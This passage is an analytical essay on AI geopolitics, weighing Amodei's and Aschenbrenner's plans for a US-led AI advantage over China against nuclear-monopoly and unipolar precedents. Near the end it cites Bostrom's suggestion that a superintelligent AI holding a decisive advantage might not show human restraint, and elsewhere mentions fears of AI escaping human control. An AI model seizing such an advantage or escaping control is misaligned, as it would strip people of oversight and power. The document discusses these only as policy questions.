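Dario Amodei of Anthropic has developed the best-known version of this reply in a series of essays. *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure the AI supply chain, build quickly, and delay its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would seek a clear advantage, "even just a temporary one", and use it to gain military superiority. It would also share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its strategy of promoting democracy, an offer Amodei compared to Atoms for Peace, the programme President Eisenhower announced in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition and taking the same deal.

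In January 2025, Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, called for a "historic advantage for the U.S. and the free world" in The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*. Later that month, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that if China could get millions of advanced chips, the world would be bipolar, with powerful AI in both the United States and China. If it couldn't, the world would be unipolar for at least a while, and the United States and its allies might gain a "commanding and long-lasting lead". Equality in AI would not satisfy Amodei, because he doubts that a bipolar world would stay balanced when China has a large industrial base and could direct more talent and money to military uses. He added in a footnote that he wanted to deny China only military dominance, not the benefits of AI for science,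 medicine and quality of life.

A year later, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that a democratic coalition with "predominance in powerful AI" could contain autocracies and limit their abuses. In May 2026, Anthropic said it wanted a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would help democracies get "favorable terms" from authoritarian states. In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that coalition members would share chips, defend one another and keep full authority over their own affairs, but would have to reject AI-powered repression. He hoped the whole world would eventually join.

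By September Amodei also wanted companies to slow down. In January he had thought this impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless, as *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) notes. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes starting with outside evaluators inside each company, followed by coordination among companies in democracies and finally an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), the plan lets democracies slow down only by as much as they are ahead of projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party.

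| Text | Advantage sought | Offer to those outside |
|---|---|---|
| *Machines of Loving Grace*, October 2024 | Clear, perhaps temporary; military superiority | Benefits in return for supporting the coalition |
| *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, January 2025 | Sole possession for a time, perhaps a lasting lead | Civilian benefits, but no military parity |
| *The Adolescence of Technology*, January 2026 | "Predominance" | No chips for China; shared norms against the worst abuses |
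| *2028*, May 2026 | 12 to 24 months | Safety talks, and cooperation under American leverage |
| *Policy on the AI Exponential*, June 2026 | Leadership by a coalition, no figure | Membership for states that meet its standards |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September 2026 | The existing lead, some of it spent on safety | Coordination, if compliance can be verified |

Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. A lead of 12 to 24 months is a third to two-thirds of that gap, and in Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028 the lead is still growing.

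The political conditions may trouble Beijing even more. Amodei imagines every dissident having an AI adviser that dictators cannot block. He wants democracies' intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and he raises the possibility that autocracy will be unacceptable once powerful AI exists. To join the coalition, China's leaders would have to give up some of the tools they use to stay in power, however good the medicines on offer.

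### Aschenbrenner's bargain from strength

Aschenbrenner proposes a deal that Beijing might find easier to accept. He argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a section of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence will bring a decisive economic and military advantage. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China and other adversaries a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in their affairs. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules and limits on dual-use applications. He too cites Atoms for Peace as a model, and he wants the deal partly to head off a last-ditch attack on the American project.

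The promise of noninterference improves on Amodei's terms because it would leave the Communist Party in power. But the offer would come when an American victory becomes obvious, which is also when China has the most reason to attack. China would have to decide quickly whether to trust it.

Atoms for Peace is also a weak precedent for such a deal. The Soviet Union had tested its own bomb four years before Eisenhower's speech, so the programme did not require the main rival to accept permanent inferiority. The programme showed how hard it is to share only the peaceful part of a technology. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor supplied by Canada, using heavy water from the United States. An AI that designs drugs could probably help design weapons too, so a government determined to keep its military lead would have good reason to hold back much of what it had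 promised.

### A promise the winner no longer needs to keep

Both offers face the commitment problem, because the United States would have to keep its promises after it no longer needed Chinese restraint.

The Quebec Agreement, Aschenbrenner's model for an inner circle of allies, is a discouraging precedent. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue their full collaboration on the bomb after the war. In August 1946, a year after the United States used the bomb, Congress passed a law that ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain. Many of the members who voted for it didn't know about the wartime agreements. Britain had to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. China has much less reason than Britain had to expect a future Congress to honour a president's promise.

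Suppose that China would lose 10 under American domination if the United States kept its promises and 100 if it broke them. In the worked example, China would have to be at least 74% confident in those promises to give up the larger attack, and at least 86% confident to give up covert sabotage. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the promises would change little if China merely thought they were more likely than not to be kept.

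China would probably judge the promise by how the United States uses the power it already has. The magazine Current Affairs calls Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic". It objects that he is handing powerful AI to a military whose commander-in-chief had just invaded one country and was trying to starve another into submission. Chinese officials could reasonably be expected to make the same point, whatever a reader thinks of the magazine's politics.

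### Assurances that could outlast the shift in power

A more reliable assurance would give China something the United States couldn't easily take back. Shared ownership would do this only in a very strong form, because Washington could cancel Chinese shares in an American company, or Chinese votes on its board, with a single law. Cheating would be harder if the model's weights were encrypted and each government held part of the key, so that neither could run the model alone. The two governments would have to build this system before the model became decisive. The system would also bring Chinese engineers close to the weights, and one unencrypted copy on either side would defeat it.

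Verified limits on military use look more promising for weapons than for software. Inspectors can't easily tell what questions an army asks its AI, but missile interceptors and submarine-tracking sensors take years to build and are hard to hide. A cap on them could protect China's nuclear deterrent throughout the shift, because China would see a violation in time to respond. But a cap wouldn't cover every threat to the deterrent. Amodei worries that AI might neutralise a deterrent by manipulating the people who operate nuclear forces or by hacking the satellites that detect launches, and neither would require much visible construction. Once the deterrent was gone, inspectors could still report a breach, but China couldn't punish it.

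The United States could also transfer models or chips gradually, so that China never fell more than an agreed distance behind. Each delivery would be useful on its own, and a missed one would warn China while it could still act. Deliveries would have to be timed by capability rather than by date, because at ten times today's pace, one missed month would put China behind by what is now ten months of progress. This remedy works only before the shift, and it contradicts the policy of Amodei, who likens selling AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

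Sharing models without chips would leave most of the imbalance in place. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in AI computing power at nine to one and argues that it will increasingly become an advantage in speed and manpower. With identical models, China could run only about a ninth as many AI researchers and workers as the United States.

In principle, control by a third party would remove the need to trust Washington. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, the Toda Peace Institute's reply to Amodei, proposes that the UN General Assembly begin a process on verifying frontier AI. A body with wider legitimacy than any one coalition would then certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. It could do useful inspections before the shift. Afterwards, it could restrain the United States only if it already controlled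 something the project needed, such as the chips or an encryption key. The UN Security Council couldn't enforce the body's rulings against the United States, which has a veto.

Washington could also show restraint first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a slowdown. Development would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. A pause is more believable than a promise because it gives up part of the American lead, but it reassures China only while China can still catch up. Amodei, in a passage Lifland quotes, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and says that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

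The cures and economic growth that both Amodei and Aschenbrenner offer would mostly arrive after the shift, because the AI needed to produce them doesn't exist yet. They could help keep the peace once a settlement was in place. But to get China to accept the settlement, the United States would have to offer assurances that worked before the shift, and each of these would leave it with less than a monopoly. Some analysts consider that an advantage. In CFR's *The AI Trilemma*, Sebastian Mallaby suggests that somewhat more powerful Chinese AI might even be stabilising.

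### How Beijing reads American dominance

The Chinese government rejected the idea behind the entente before Amodei proposed it. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, opposes drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries' AI development, both of which Amodei's coalition would openly do.

Chinese leaders made a counteroffer in July 2025. Three days after the White House released its AI Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang warned a conference in Shanghai that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. He proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and his government published a global action plan that favours open-source models, help for poorer countries and a leading role for the United Nations. Xi Jinping promoted the organisation to Asia-Pacific leaders that autumn.

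These proposals respond mainly to American dominance of markets, chips and standards. They would also help Chinese companies find customers abroad. They don't include a cap on superintelligence or intrusive inspections of Chinese laboratories, so they would do little to reassure Washington, just as Amodei's coalition does little to reassure Beijing.

Chinese analysts also look for interests behind American talk of safety. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai examines the commercial and political considerations behind Amodei's June essay, and the gap between technology companies' safety claims and their interests. The suspicion has some basis because export controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. That doesn't prove Amodei is insincere, but an offer of shared benefits will persuade few people in Beijing if they read it as lobbying.

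American breakthroughs can alarm Chinese specialists even without official talk of dominance. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who wrote, after the company announced its model Claude Mythos Preview, that China was still sharpening swords while the other side had "suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun".

### Whether China is racing for AGI

Those who think Beijing is racing can point to its spending, its military plans and the ambitions of Chinese companies. Anthropic describes the Communist Party as highly motivated to make China the leading AI power, with tens of billions of dollars invested in AI and chips. Chinese military strategists hope that "intelligentization", the spread of AI through their forces, will let them catch up with and then surpass the American military. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI only a step towards superintelligence,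 his company's ultimate goal.

China's national policy seems to emphasize adopting AI more than reaching AGI first. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi called for AI development to be strongly oriented towards applications. The "AI Plus" plan, which the State Council published that August, aims to spread AI through industry, science and public services. Its main targets are for the use of AI agents and smart devices, and it sets no deadline for AGI. In September 2025, Chinese regulators reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's AI chips. If the government had expected the first AGI to decide the balance of power, it would probably have wanted every chip it could get.

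Chinese computing power is also very limited. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. This is weaker evidence about Beijing's intentions, because export controls account for much of the gap. Turning away Nvidia's chips could also be a way to build up domestic suppliers for a longer race.

The evidence better fits a Chinese government that wants to lead in AI generally but hasn't made its strategy depend on reaching AGI first. This agrees with the doubts of Stokes and of Rendall and colleagues. If this reading is right, China may tolerate the present American lead without a bargain. That tolerance could end if Chinese leaders came to believe what Amodei and Aschenbrenner believe about the consequences of losing.

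### Whether a Chinese lead would be so dangerous

Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A lead could mean better test scores, better cyberattacks or more factory robots, and one country might not lead in all of them. Amodei's example of military domination is AI-driven drones, which also require minerals, factories and trained units. Bauschard adds that Amodei fears AI will escape human control but, when discussing China, assumes it will obey Beijing. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* similarly criticizes American policy for coming to assume that China would gain "unspecified advantages" from reaching AGI first.

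Amodei is more specific in his January 2026 essay. He describes autonomous drone armies, surveillance that could find every dissenter, personalised propaganda and superhuman strategic advice, and he warns that the leader's advantage could keep growing. Bauschard's point about factories also partly supports Amodei's argument, because China's industrial base would make it easier for the country to turn a lead in software into drones.

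The case is strongest on repression, since China already uses AI to monitor its citizens. But a government can repress its own people without leading the world in AI, and Amodei himself says that a balance of power would not prevent such repression. An American lead would protect Chinese citizens only if the United States used it to change how China is governed, which Beijing would want a guarantee against.

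Amodei admits that nuclear deterrence might still prevent conquest in a world with powerful AI, but thinks the stakes are too high to count on it. That is a sensible way for an American to think about a Chinese lead, and a Chinese planner can apply the same reasoning to an American one. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could look to China "like a closing window", and cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics that includes a move against Taiwan among Beijing's possible responses.

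Amodei's answer to Bauschard therefore makes reassurance harder. The more convincingly he shows that no country could safely live under a rival's AI, the higher D becomes for China. If Bauschard is right that a lead matters less than Amodei claims, China could put up with an American lead more easily, but the United States would also gain less from it.

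## Nuclear superiority as a precedent

History provides some evidence about whether a lead gives a country control over its rivals and whether pursuing one provokes an attack. From August 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and for about two decades afterwards it had many more than the Soviet Union. No rival attacked the American project, but American leaders found it hard to use their lead to win concessions.

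### A monopoly of four years

The historian David Holloway writes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that President Truman used the bomb mainly to make Japan surrender, but also believed it would help him deal with Stalin. Truman didn't foresee how strongly Stalin would react, according to the reference article *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*. Stalin took the bombing as a move against the Soviet Union. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, he set up a committee under Lavrenty Beria, his secret police chief, which turned a small research effort into a crash programme.

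Soviet scientists had a detailed description of the plutonium bomb from spies at Los Alamos, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, and their first bomb was nearly a copy of it. They tested it on 29 August 1949, 20 months later than the Soviet government had planned but several years earlier than the CIA had thought probable. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), Holloway estimated that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any spying. Better security might therefore have prolonged the US monopoly by two or three years, but not permanently.

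The American arsenal was also small. The United States had nine bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and about 50 in 1948. In May 1949 a military committee reported that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The war plan that followed assumed that the Soviet army would overrun most of Western Europe. The Allies would hold Britain and North Africa and fight their way back, much as they had after 1942. Holloway thinks, from fragmentary evidence, that Soviet planners expected much the same war. Neither side thought the bomb could win such a war alone, so the American nuclear monopoly fell well short of what Hendrycks and colleagues mean by a strategic monopoly.

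### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan for international control of atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage everything that could contribute to a bomb, from uranium mines to reactors, and inspect all countries for secret work. No member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a state that cheated. The United States would stop making bombs and give up those it had, but only after the controls were working.

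Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within three months, and agree on controls afterwards. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union never gave it.

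Each government wanted the other to give up its main advantage first. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its research while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check whether Soviet scientists had stopped work. Neither side could be confident that the other would do its part later.

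In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the episode for lessons about AI. They found that radical schemes for international control can gain broad support when a technology is dangerous enough, but that the support may be tenuous and cynical. They also warned that secrecy can do harm. Aschenbrenner's proposed bargain with China has the same sequencing problem as the Baruch Plan.

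### Russell's ultimatum and the case for preventive war

Hendrycks and colleagues cite Bertrand Russell as an advocate of preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. But *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (Perkins, 1994) shows from more than a dozen speeches and articles that he publicly proposed an ultimatum. The West would demand that the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy or join a world government, and would go to war if it refused. Russell usually expected the Soviet Union to accept. In December 1947 he told a London audience that he was "inclined to think that Russia would acquiesce". He wanted the West to act soon, while it alone had the bomb.

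Russell became more pessimistic in 1948, after a communist coup in Czechoslovakia and as the Soviet Union continued to reject the Baruch Plan. In a private letter that May, he still endorsed the threat but wrote, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war." Perkins considers this harsher position hard to defend morally and believes Russell expressed it only once. The difference between a threat and a plan for war matters less if the threat is likely to fail, and Stalin's conduct suggests that this one would have failed. Stalin was deliberately stubborn under American pressure because he feared that any sign of weakness would invite more pressure.

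Some American military planners considered striking first. Gentile found in "Planning for Preventive War, 1945-1950" that the idea became widespread after World War II, but that leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans believed their country should never strike the first blow.

The debate grew more open after the Soviet test. Marc Trachtenberg's "A 'Wasting Asset'", a study of American strategy from 1949 to 1954, traces it. The title refers to the American nuclear lead, which would lose its value as the Soviet arsenal grew and leave the United States in the position of Fearon's declining state. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war "to compel cooperation for peace", and the administration disowned the remark. The following month, the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson after he told a reporter he could destroy the Soviet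 Union's atomic sites in a week. President Eisenhower privately raised the question of preventive war in 1953, but his government formally rejected it at the end of 1954.

Other officials hoped that a larger lead would bring victory without war. Trachtenberg (1999), in *Making Grand Strategy*, argues that NSC-68, the government's best-known strategy paper of 1950, aimed to build up so much military power that the United States could push the Soviet Union back without fighting. He thinks historians have misread it as a plan for containment. The build-up took two years, and by then Truman was about to leave office. Eisenhower cut military spending and settled for a mainly defensive policy. A strategy of AI dominance would face a similar problem, because the government that builds the lead may have to leave its successor to decide how to use it.

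*Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1* (Jervis, Betts and colleagues, 2012) discusses how strong this impulse towards preventive war was. Richard Betts praises Trachtenberg for admitting that the evidence changed his mind about how common the impulse was, but finds him a little too sympathetic to its logic.

Burdette and Demelash find that a state with AGI may be more likely to attack than a state trying to catch up, but the United States held back when it had a nuclear monopoly, a hostile rival and officials who wanted to attack. Some of its reasons might not apply to AI. It had few bombs, it didn't know where all the Soviet sites were, and its allies in Europe would have suffered the reprisals. It also thought it had more time. A state leading in AI that could disable a rival's data centres with software would face fewer of these obstacles.

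### What the lead obtained

Truman never explicitly threatened the Soviet Union with the bomb, but Soviet leaders had it in mind. At the London meeting of foreign ministers in September 1945, American diplomats hoped the bomb would make the Soviet delegation more willing to compromise. The delegation instead became less flexible, under a policy Stalin called "tenacity and steadfastness". Holloway thinks the bomb made the Soviet Union more cautious about starting a war but also less willing to make concessions.

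The United States used its atomic monopoly most openly for diplomacy in July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of West Berlin, when Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe. These aircraft were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. The blockade continued until May 1949, and the city survived because Western aircraft supplied it. The monopoly also gave Americans the confidence to promise to defend Western Europe in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949. This was an important gain, but it protected territory the West already held. The monopoly did not loosen Soviet control of Eastern Europe or stop the communists from winning the Chinese civil war.

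A large numerical lead had similar limits in the Korean War. In late 1950 the United States had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union perhaps five. China, which had none, still sent its army against American forces. Chinese leaders who favoured entering the war argued that their alliance with the Soviet Union would deter an atomic attack, and Stalin assured Mao that the United States wasn't ready for a "big war". American officials studied whether to use the bomb and found few good targets in Korea. Attacking Chinese cities would have widened the war, and the NATO allies were strongly opposed. Eisenhower later said that his nuclear threats had produced the armistice of July 1953, but Holloway, drawing on Russian archives, considers Stalin's death that March the better explanation.

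### Whether the side with more warheads wins

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, made the best-known statistical case that superiority helps. He split 20 crises between nuclear powers into pairs of opponents and counted each pair once from each side, which gave 52 observations. The side with more warheads achieved its basic goals in 14 of 26 cases, and the side with fewer in 4 of 26. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter of his 2018 book, estimates that the superior side is over ten times as likely to succeed as the inferior side. The raw rates from 2013 differ by a factor of only 3.5, so the larger figure seems to depend on how his statistical model adjusts for other differences. The 52 observations also contain less information than 52 independent ones would, because one side's victory often means the other's defeat and several pairs come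 from the same crisis.

*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013), published in the same journal issue, reached a much more sceptical conclusion. Sechser and Fuhrmann examined more than 200 military threats from 1918 to 2001 in which one state demanded that another change its behaviour. Nuclear states succeeded about 20% of the time and other states about 32%. After adjusting for other factors, they found that nuclear states did no better. They argue that a threat works best when a state can seize what it wants or can punish a refusal with little harm to its own interests. Nuclear weapons are bad at taking territory, and using them would severely harm the interests of the state that did so.

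| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The nuclear power with more warheads against the one with fewer | States with nuclear weapons against states without |
| Cases | 52 observations from 20 crises | More than 200 threats |
| Success | A state achieves its basic goals, which may mean keeping what it has | The target gives in to a demand without a major fight |
| Result | 54% against 15% | About 20% against 32% |

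Both results could be correct, because a state that only wants to keep what it has can count as a winner in Kroenig's data without making any demand. A dominance strategy aims to set terms for rivals, which usually means making them do something they would otherwise refuse. Sechser and Fuhrmann's definition of success therefore fits this strategy better, though their data mostly compare nuclear states with non-nuclear ones rather than large arsenals with small ones.

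In an online debate about the two articles, Kroenig called Sechser and Fuhrmann's results bizarre. In 10 of 29 cases in their appendix's statistical models, having nuclear weapons made a threat significantly less likely to succeed. A few models also suggested that states with weaker conventional forces did better. Kroenig took these results as a sign that their new dataset was faulty. A reader replied that the finding about conventional forces was statistically significant at the usual level in only one of 69 models, so there was no pattern to explain. Kroenig's objection is a reason to check the data, but a surprising result is weak evidence of an error.

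Both studies have a deeper problem, which is that governments choose which crises to enter and which threats to make. Suppose a nuclear power has ten disputes. Six rivals are so afraid of it that they give in before it threatens anyone. It threatens the other four, which are more determined, and only one yields. A dataset of threats would show a 25% success rate, although the nuclear power got its way in seven of the ten disputes. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, argue that both sides of the debate have drawn unwarranted conclusions because most studies don't account properly for such choices. Sechser and Fuhrmann did test for selection effects, but no statistical method can easily account for disputes in which the rival gave in before a threat was made.

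Explicit nuclear threats are also very rare. H-Diplo's *Roundtable XI-15*, a discussion of Sechser and Fuhrmann's later book, counts 19. Dan Reiter, one of the reviewers, compares the cases without an explicit nuclear threat to drivers obeying a traffic officer who happens to carry a gun, which probably has little to do with why they obey. *Standoffs*, a chapter of that book, acknowledges that many scholars hold the opposite view, that nuclear weapons put pressure on an opponent even when nobody mentions them.

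Later work has not settled the matter, though much of it is unfavourable to Kroenig. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, in *Survivability Not Superiority*, re-examined the relationship and gave more weight to whether an arsenal could survive an attack than to its size. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* also casts doubt on whether states benefit from competing for larger arsenals. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) suggests that researchers disagree because nuclear crises don't all work the same way. Results therefore depend on which cases a researcher includes and how the researcher codes them.

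### Why superiority might stop mattering

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic argument against the value of nuclear superiority, most fully in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). Until nuclear weapons existed, a state had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. Under mutual assured destruction, the side that is losing can still destroy the other, and extra warheads don't change this. Like Fearon, Jervis expected the outcome of a crisis to depend mainly on which side cared more about the issue.

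Kroenig accepts that both sides can retaliate but argues that their losses could still be unequal, which might affect who backs down first. Suppose a state that values winning a dispute at 5 would lose 100 in a nuclear war. It should accept up to a 5% risk of war before backing down. If superiority halved its losses to 50, it could accept a 10% risk and outlast an opponent with the same stake that still expected to lose 100. But if that opponent valued winning at 12, it would accept a 12% risk and outlast the superior side. Jervis emphasises this difference in stakes, and would add that leaders facing the loss of their main cities are unlikely to be much bolder just because the enemy would lose more.

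The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 fits either account. The Soviet Union, with around 3,000 warheads against about 25,000 for the United States, withdrew its missiles from Cuba. But the United States also had far stronger conventional forces nearby, and it secretly agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey. Several of President Kennedy's advisers later wrote that nuclear superiority had not decided the outcome. The American lead also helped cause the crisis, since Nikita Khrushchev sent the missiles partly to narrow that lead, and the crisis may be the closest that nuclear superiority came to provoking an attack.

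### A first strike on Russia

The argument that superiority doesn't matter depends on both sides being able to retaliate. Lieber and Press (2006), in *The End of MAD?*, claimed that this was ceasing to be true. American weapons had improved, Russia's forces had decayed, and China had modernised slowly. Lieber and Press concluded that the United States was close to "nuclear primacy", the ability to destroy both countries' long-range nuclear forces in a first strike. In their model, a surprise attack on Russia had a reasonable chance of success if Russian forces were at normal peacetime readiness. An attack on forces already on alert would probably fail.

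Such an attack must be nearly perfect. As a hypothetical example, suppose Russia had 300 missile silos and each American warhead had a 90% chance of destroying its target. Two warheads per silo would raise this to 99%, but on average three silos would survive, and the chance of destroying all 300 would be only about 5%. A third warhead per silo would raise that chance to about 74%. This calculation treats every failure as independent, but a single fault affecting many warheads could ruin the plan. It also leaves out submarines and mobile launchers.

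Russian commentators reacted angrily. *Beyond MAD* (Safranchuk, 2006) reports that they considered the claim illogical and irresponsible, and speculated about why Americans had published it. The Russian arms analyst Pavel Podvig wrote in *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006) that the argument looked convincing at first. Peter Flory, a Pentagon official, denied that the United States deliberately designed its weapons to destroy other countries' nuclear forces. In *Nuclear primacy again* (2006), Podvig sided with Lieber and Press on that point, because a country can have such a capability without intending to acquire it. A rival has to plan for what the weapons can do, whether or not their designers intended it.

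Lantis, Sauer and colleagues (2007), in *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?*, questioned the value of nuclear primacy, even if it existed. Jeffrey Lantis noted that the United States already had complete nuclear superiority over Iran and North Korea but couldn't stop either country's nuclear programme. Near-primacy had not restrained Russia or slowed China's military build-up. Tom Sauer quoted Henry Kissinger's 1974 question, "What in the name of God is strategic superiority?", and argued that a single weapon certain to survive would be enough to deter the United States.

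Sauer also predicted that neither Russia nor China would do much to close the gap, because neither felt threatened by the United States. That prediction now looks wrong, and any primacy the United States had in 2006 was also temporary. Russia has developed new weapons designed to get past American missile defences. Sauer put China's arsenal at 80 to 130 weapons, and by the mid-2020s the Pentagon estimated that it had more than 600. China probably had several motives, but the growth of its arsenal is what one would expect from a government that doubted it could retaliate.

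### Why planners kept looking for an advantage

The superpowers kept competing after both could retaliate, though Jervis's argument implies they should have stopped. *In Search of Superiority* (Njolstad, 1994) describes American nuclear policy throughout the Cold War as a search for superiority, even in the years when officials spoke of mutual assured destruction.

"Stalking the Secure Second Strike" (2015), by Austin Long and Brendan Green, describes how the United States put great effort from the 1970s into finding the weapons that were supposed to guarantee Soviet retaliation. It tracked submarines with underwater listening networks and its own submarines, and used intercepted signals to look for mobile missiles. Long and Green argue that the United States was much better at this than most scholars had assumed. In "The MAD Who Wasn't There" (2017), they add that Soviet leaders worried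 that their own forces might not survive.

This evidence weakens Fearon's case that AGI is unlikely to threaten a nuclear deterrent. Tracking submarines is one of the steps towards a strategic monopoly, and the United States learned to track many of them decades ago without AI. Yet American leaders were never confident enough in a first strike to attempt one, and the Soviet Union kept its arsenal and its sphere of influence. Long and Green's work is therefore better evidence that governments will seek this kind of advantage, and that rivals will fear it, than that anyone can use it.

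### What the precedent can show about AI

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom uses the American nuclear monopoly as an example of a possibly decisive advantage that a country never used to take control of the world. He writes that the United States could in theory have expanded its arsenal and threatened to destroy any rival's nuclear programme, or used its bombs as a bargaining chip to create a strong world government. He suggests that human governments hold back because of scruples, uncertainty and internal disagreement, and that a superintelligent AI with a similar advantage might not hold back.

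These years give some support to the case for an American AI lead, since the United States won the nuclear race and neither started a war nor was attacked. But its lead was short, other countries copied the technology, and the United States obtained little that the Soviet Union didn't want to give. Aschenbrenner would answer that an atomic bomb could not design a better bomb, so the technology the Soviet Union had to match was fairly fixed, whereas an intelligence recursion would improve the leader's AI faster than a rival could catch up. This is a reasonable objection to the precedent, but a rival that expected such a recursion would have a much stronger motive to attack early than Stalin had.

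Stalin also had no way to attack the American project. The Soviet Union was an ally of the United States during the war, and in 1945 it had no missiles or bombers capable of a serious attack on the plants in Tennessee and Washington State. It could only spy on them and build its own. When the Allies feared a German bomb and could reach part of the German programme, they sent saboteurs and then bombers against the plant in Norway that supplied its heavy water. China could try to hack an American AI laboratory today, and its missiles can reach American data centres. The lack of an attack in 1945 is therefore weak evidence that China would tolerate a bid for superintelligence.

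## Unipolar stability as a precedent

The years after the Cold War look more encouraging for supporters of an AI lead. When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, the United States was far stronger than any other country, and it has not fought a war with another great power since. Political scientists call a system with one dominant state unipolar, and most of them expected this system to be brief and prone to conflict. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, Wohlforth (1999) argued that it would be durable and peaceful, and that the main threat to it was American withdrawal from world affairs.

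### A lead too wide to contest

States often respond to a dangerously strong country by balancing against it, which means building up their own forces or forming alliances. William Wohlforth argues that balancing stops being worthwhile once the leader is strong enough. Rivals then have no realistic hope of winning a war or a long arms race, so they stop competing for first place. They also have less reason to fight each other, because the leader can intervene in their quarrels and everyone knows that the side it backs would win.

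Balancing is difficult even against a weaker leader. Each state wants the others to bear the burden, most states worry more about their neighbours than about a distant power, and an alliance limits its members' freedom. Napoleon defeated five coalitions, and in 1811 Russia was still largely cooperating with him. The sixth coalition succeeded only after his disastrous invasion of Russia showed that France was weaker than it looked.

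Wohlforth compared the United States with earlier leading states, mainly by economic output and military spending. He also looked at research and high-technology production, in case those older measures missed modern sources of power. By his figures for about 2000, the United States accounted for 43% of the economic output of the seven strongest states, 55% of their military spending and 80% of their military research.

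He developed the argument with Stephen Brooks, a colleague at Dartmouth College. In *American Primacy in Perspective*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2002) emphasised that the United States led in every important kind of power at once. Britain in the early 1870s had the best navy, but its economy was no larger than America's, and France and Russia had bigger armies. In 2003 the United States was due to spend more on defence than the next 15 to 20 countries combined, using only 3.5% of its GDP.

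They also thought geography made American power easier to accept. Oceans separate the United States from the other major powers, while China, Russia and Japan can't arm themselves against it without alarming one another. This argument would apply poorly to superintelligence, because an AI that could break into command systems or design a disarming strike would be as dangerous to China if it ran in Texas as if it ran in Taiwan.

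### Wars against weaker states

In *Unrest Assured* (2011), Monteiro accepted that a unipolar world has no wars between great powers, since it has only one great power. But he pointed out that the United States had been at war for 13 of the 22 years since the Cold War ended. The table gives his counts, in which a "great-power year" is one year of one great power's existence.

| | 1816–1945, several great powers | 1946–1989, two | 1990–2011, one |
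|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
| Of these, years at war | 143 (18%) | 14 (16%) | 13 (59%) |
| Wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| Wars per 100 great-power years | 4.2 | 3.4 | 18.2 |

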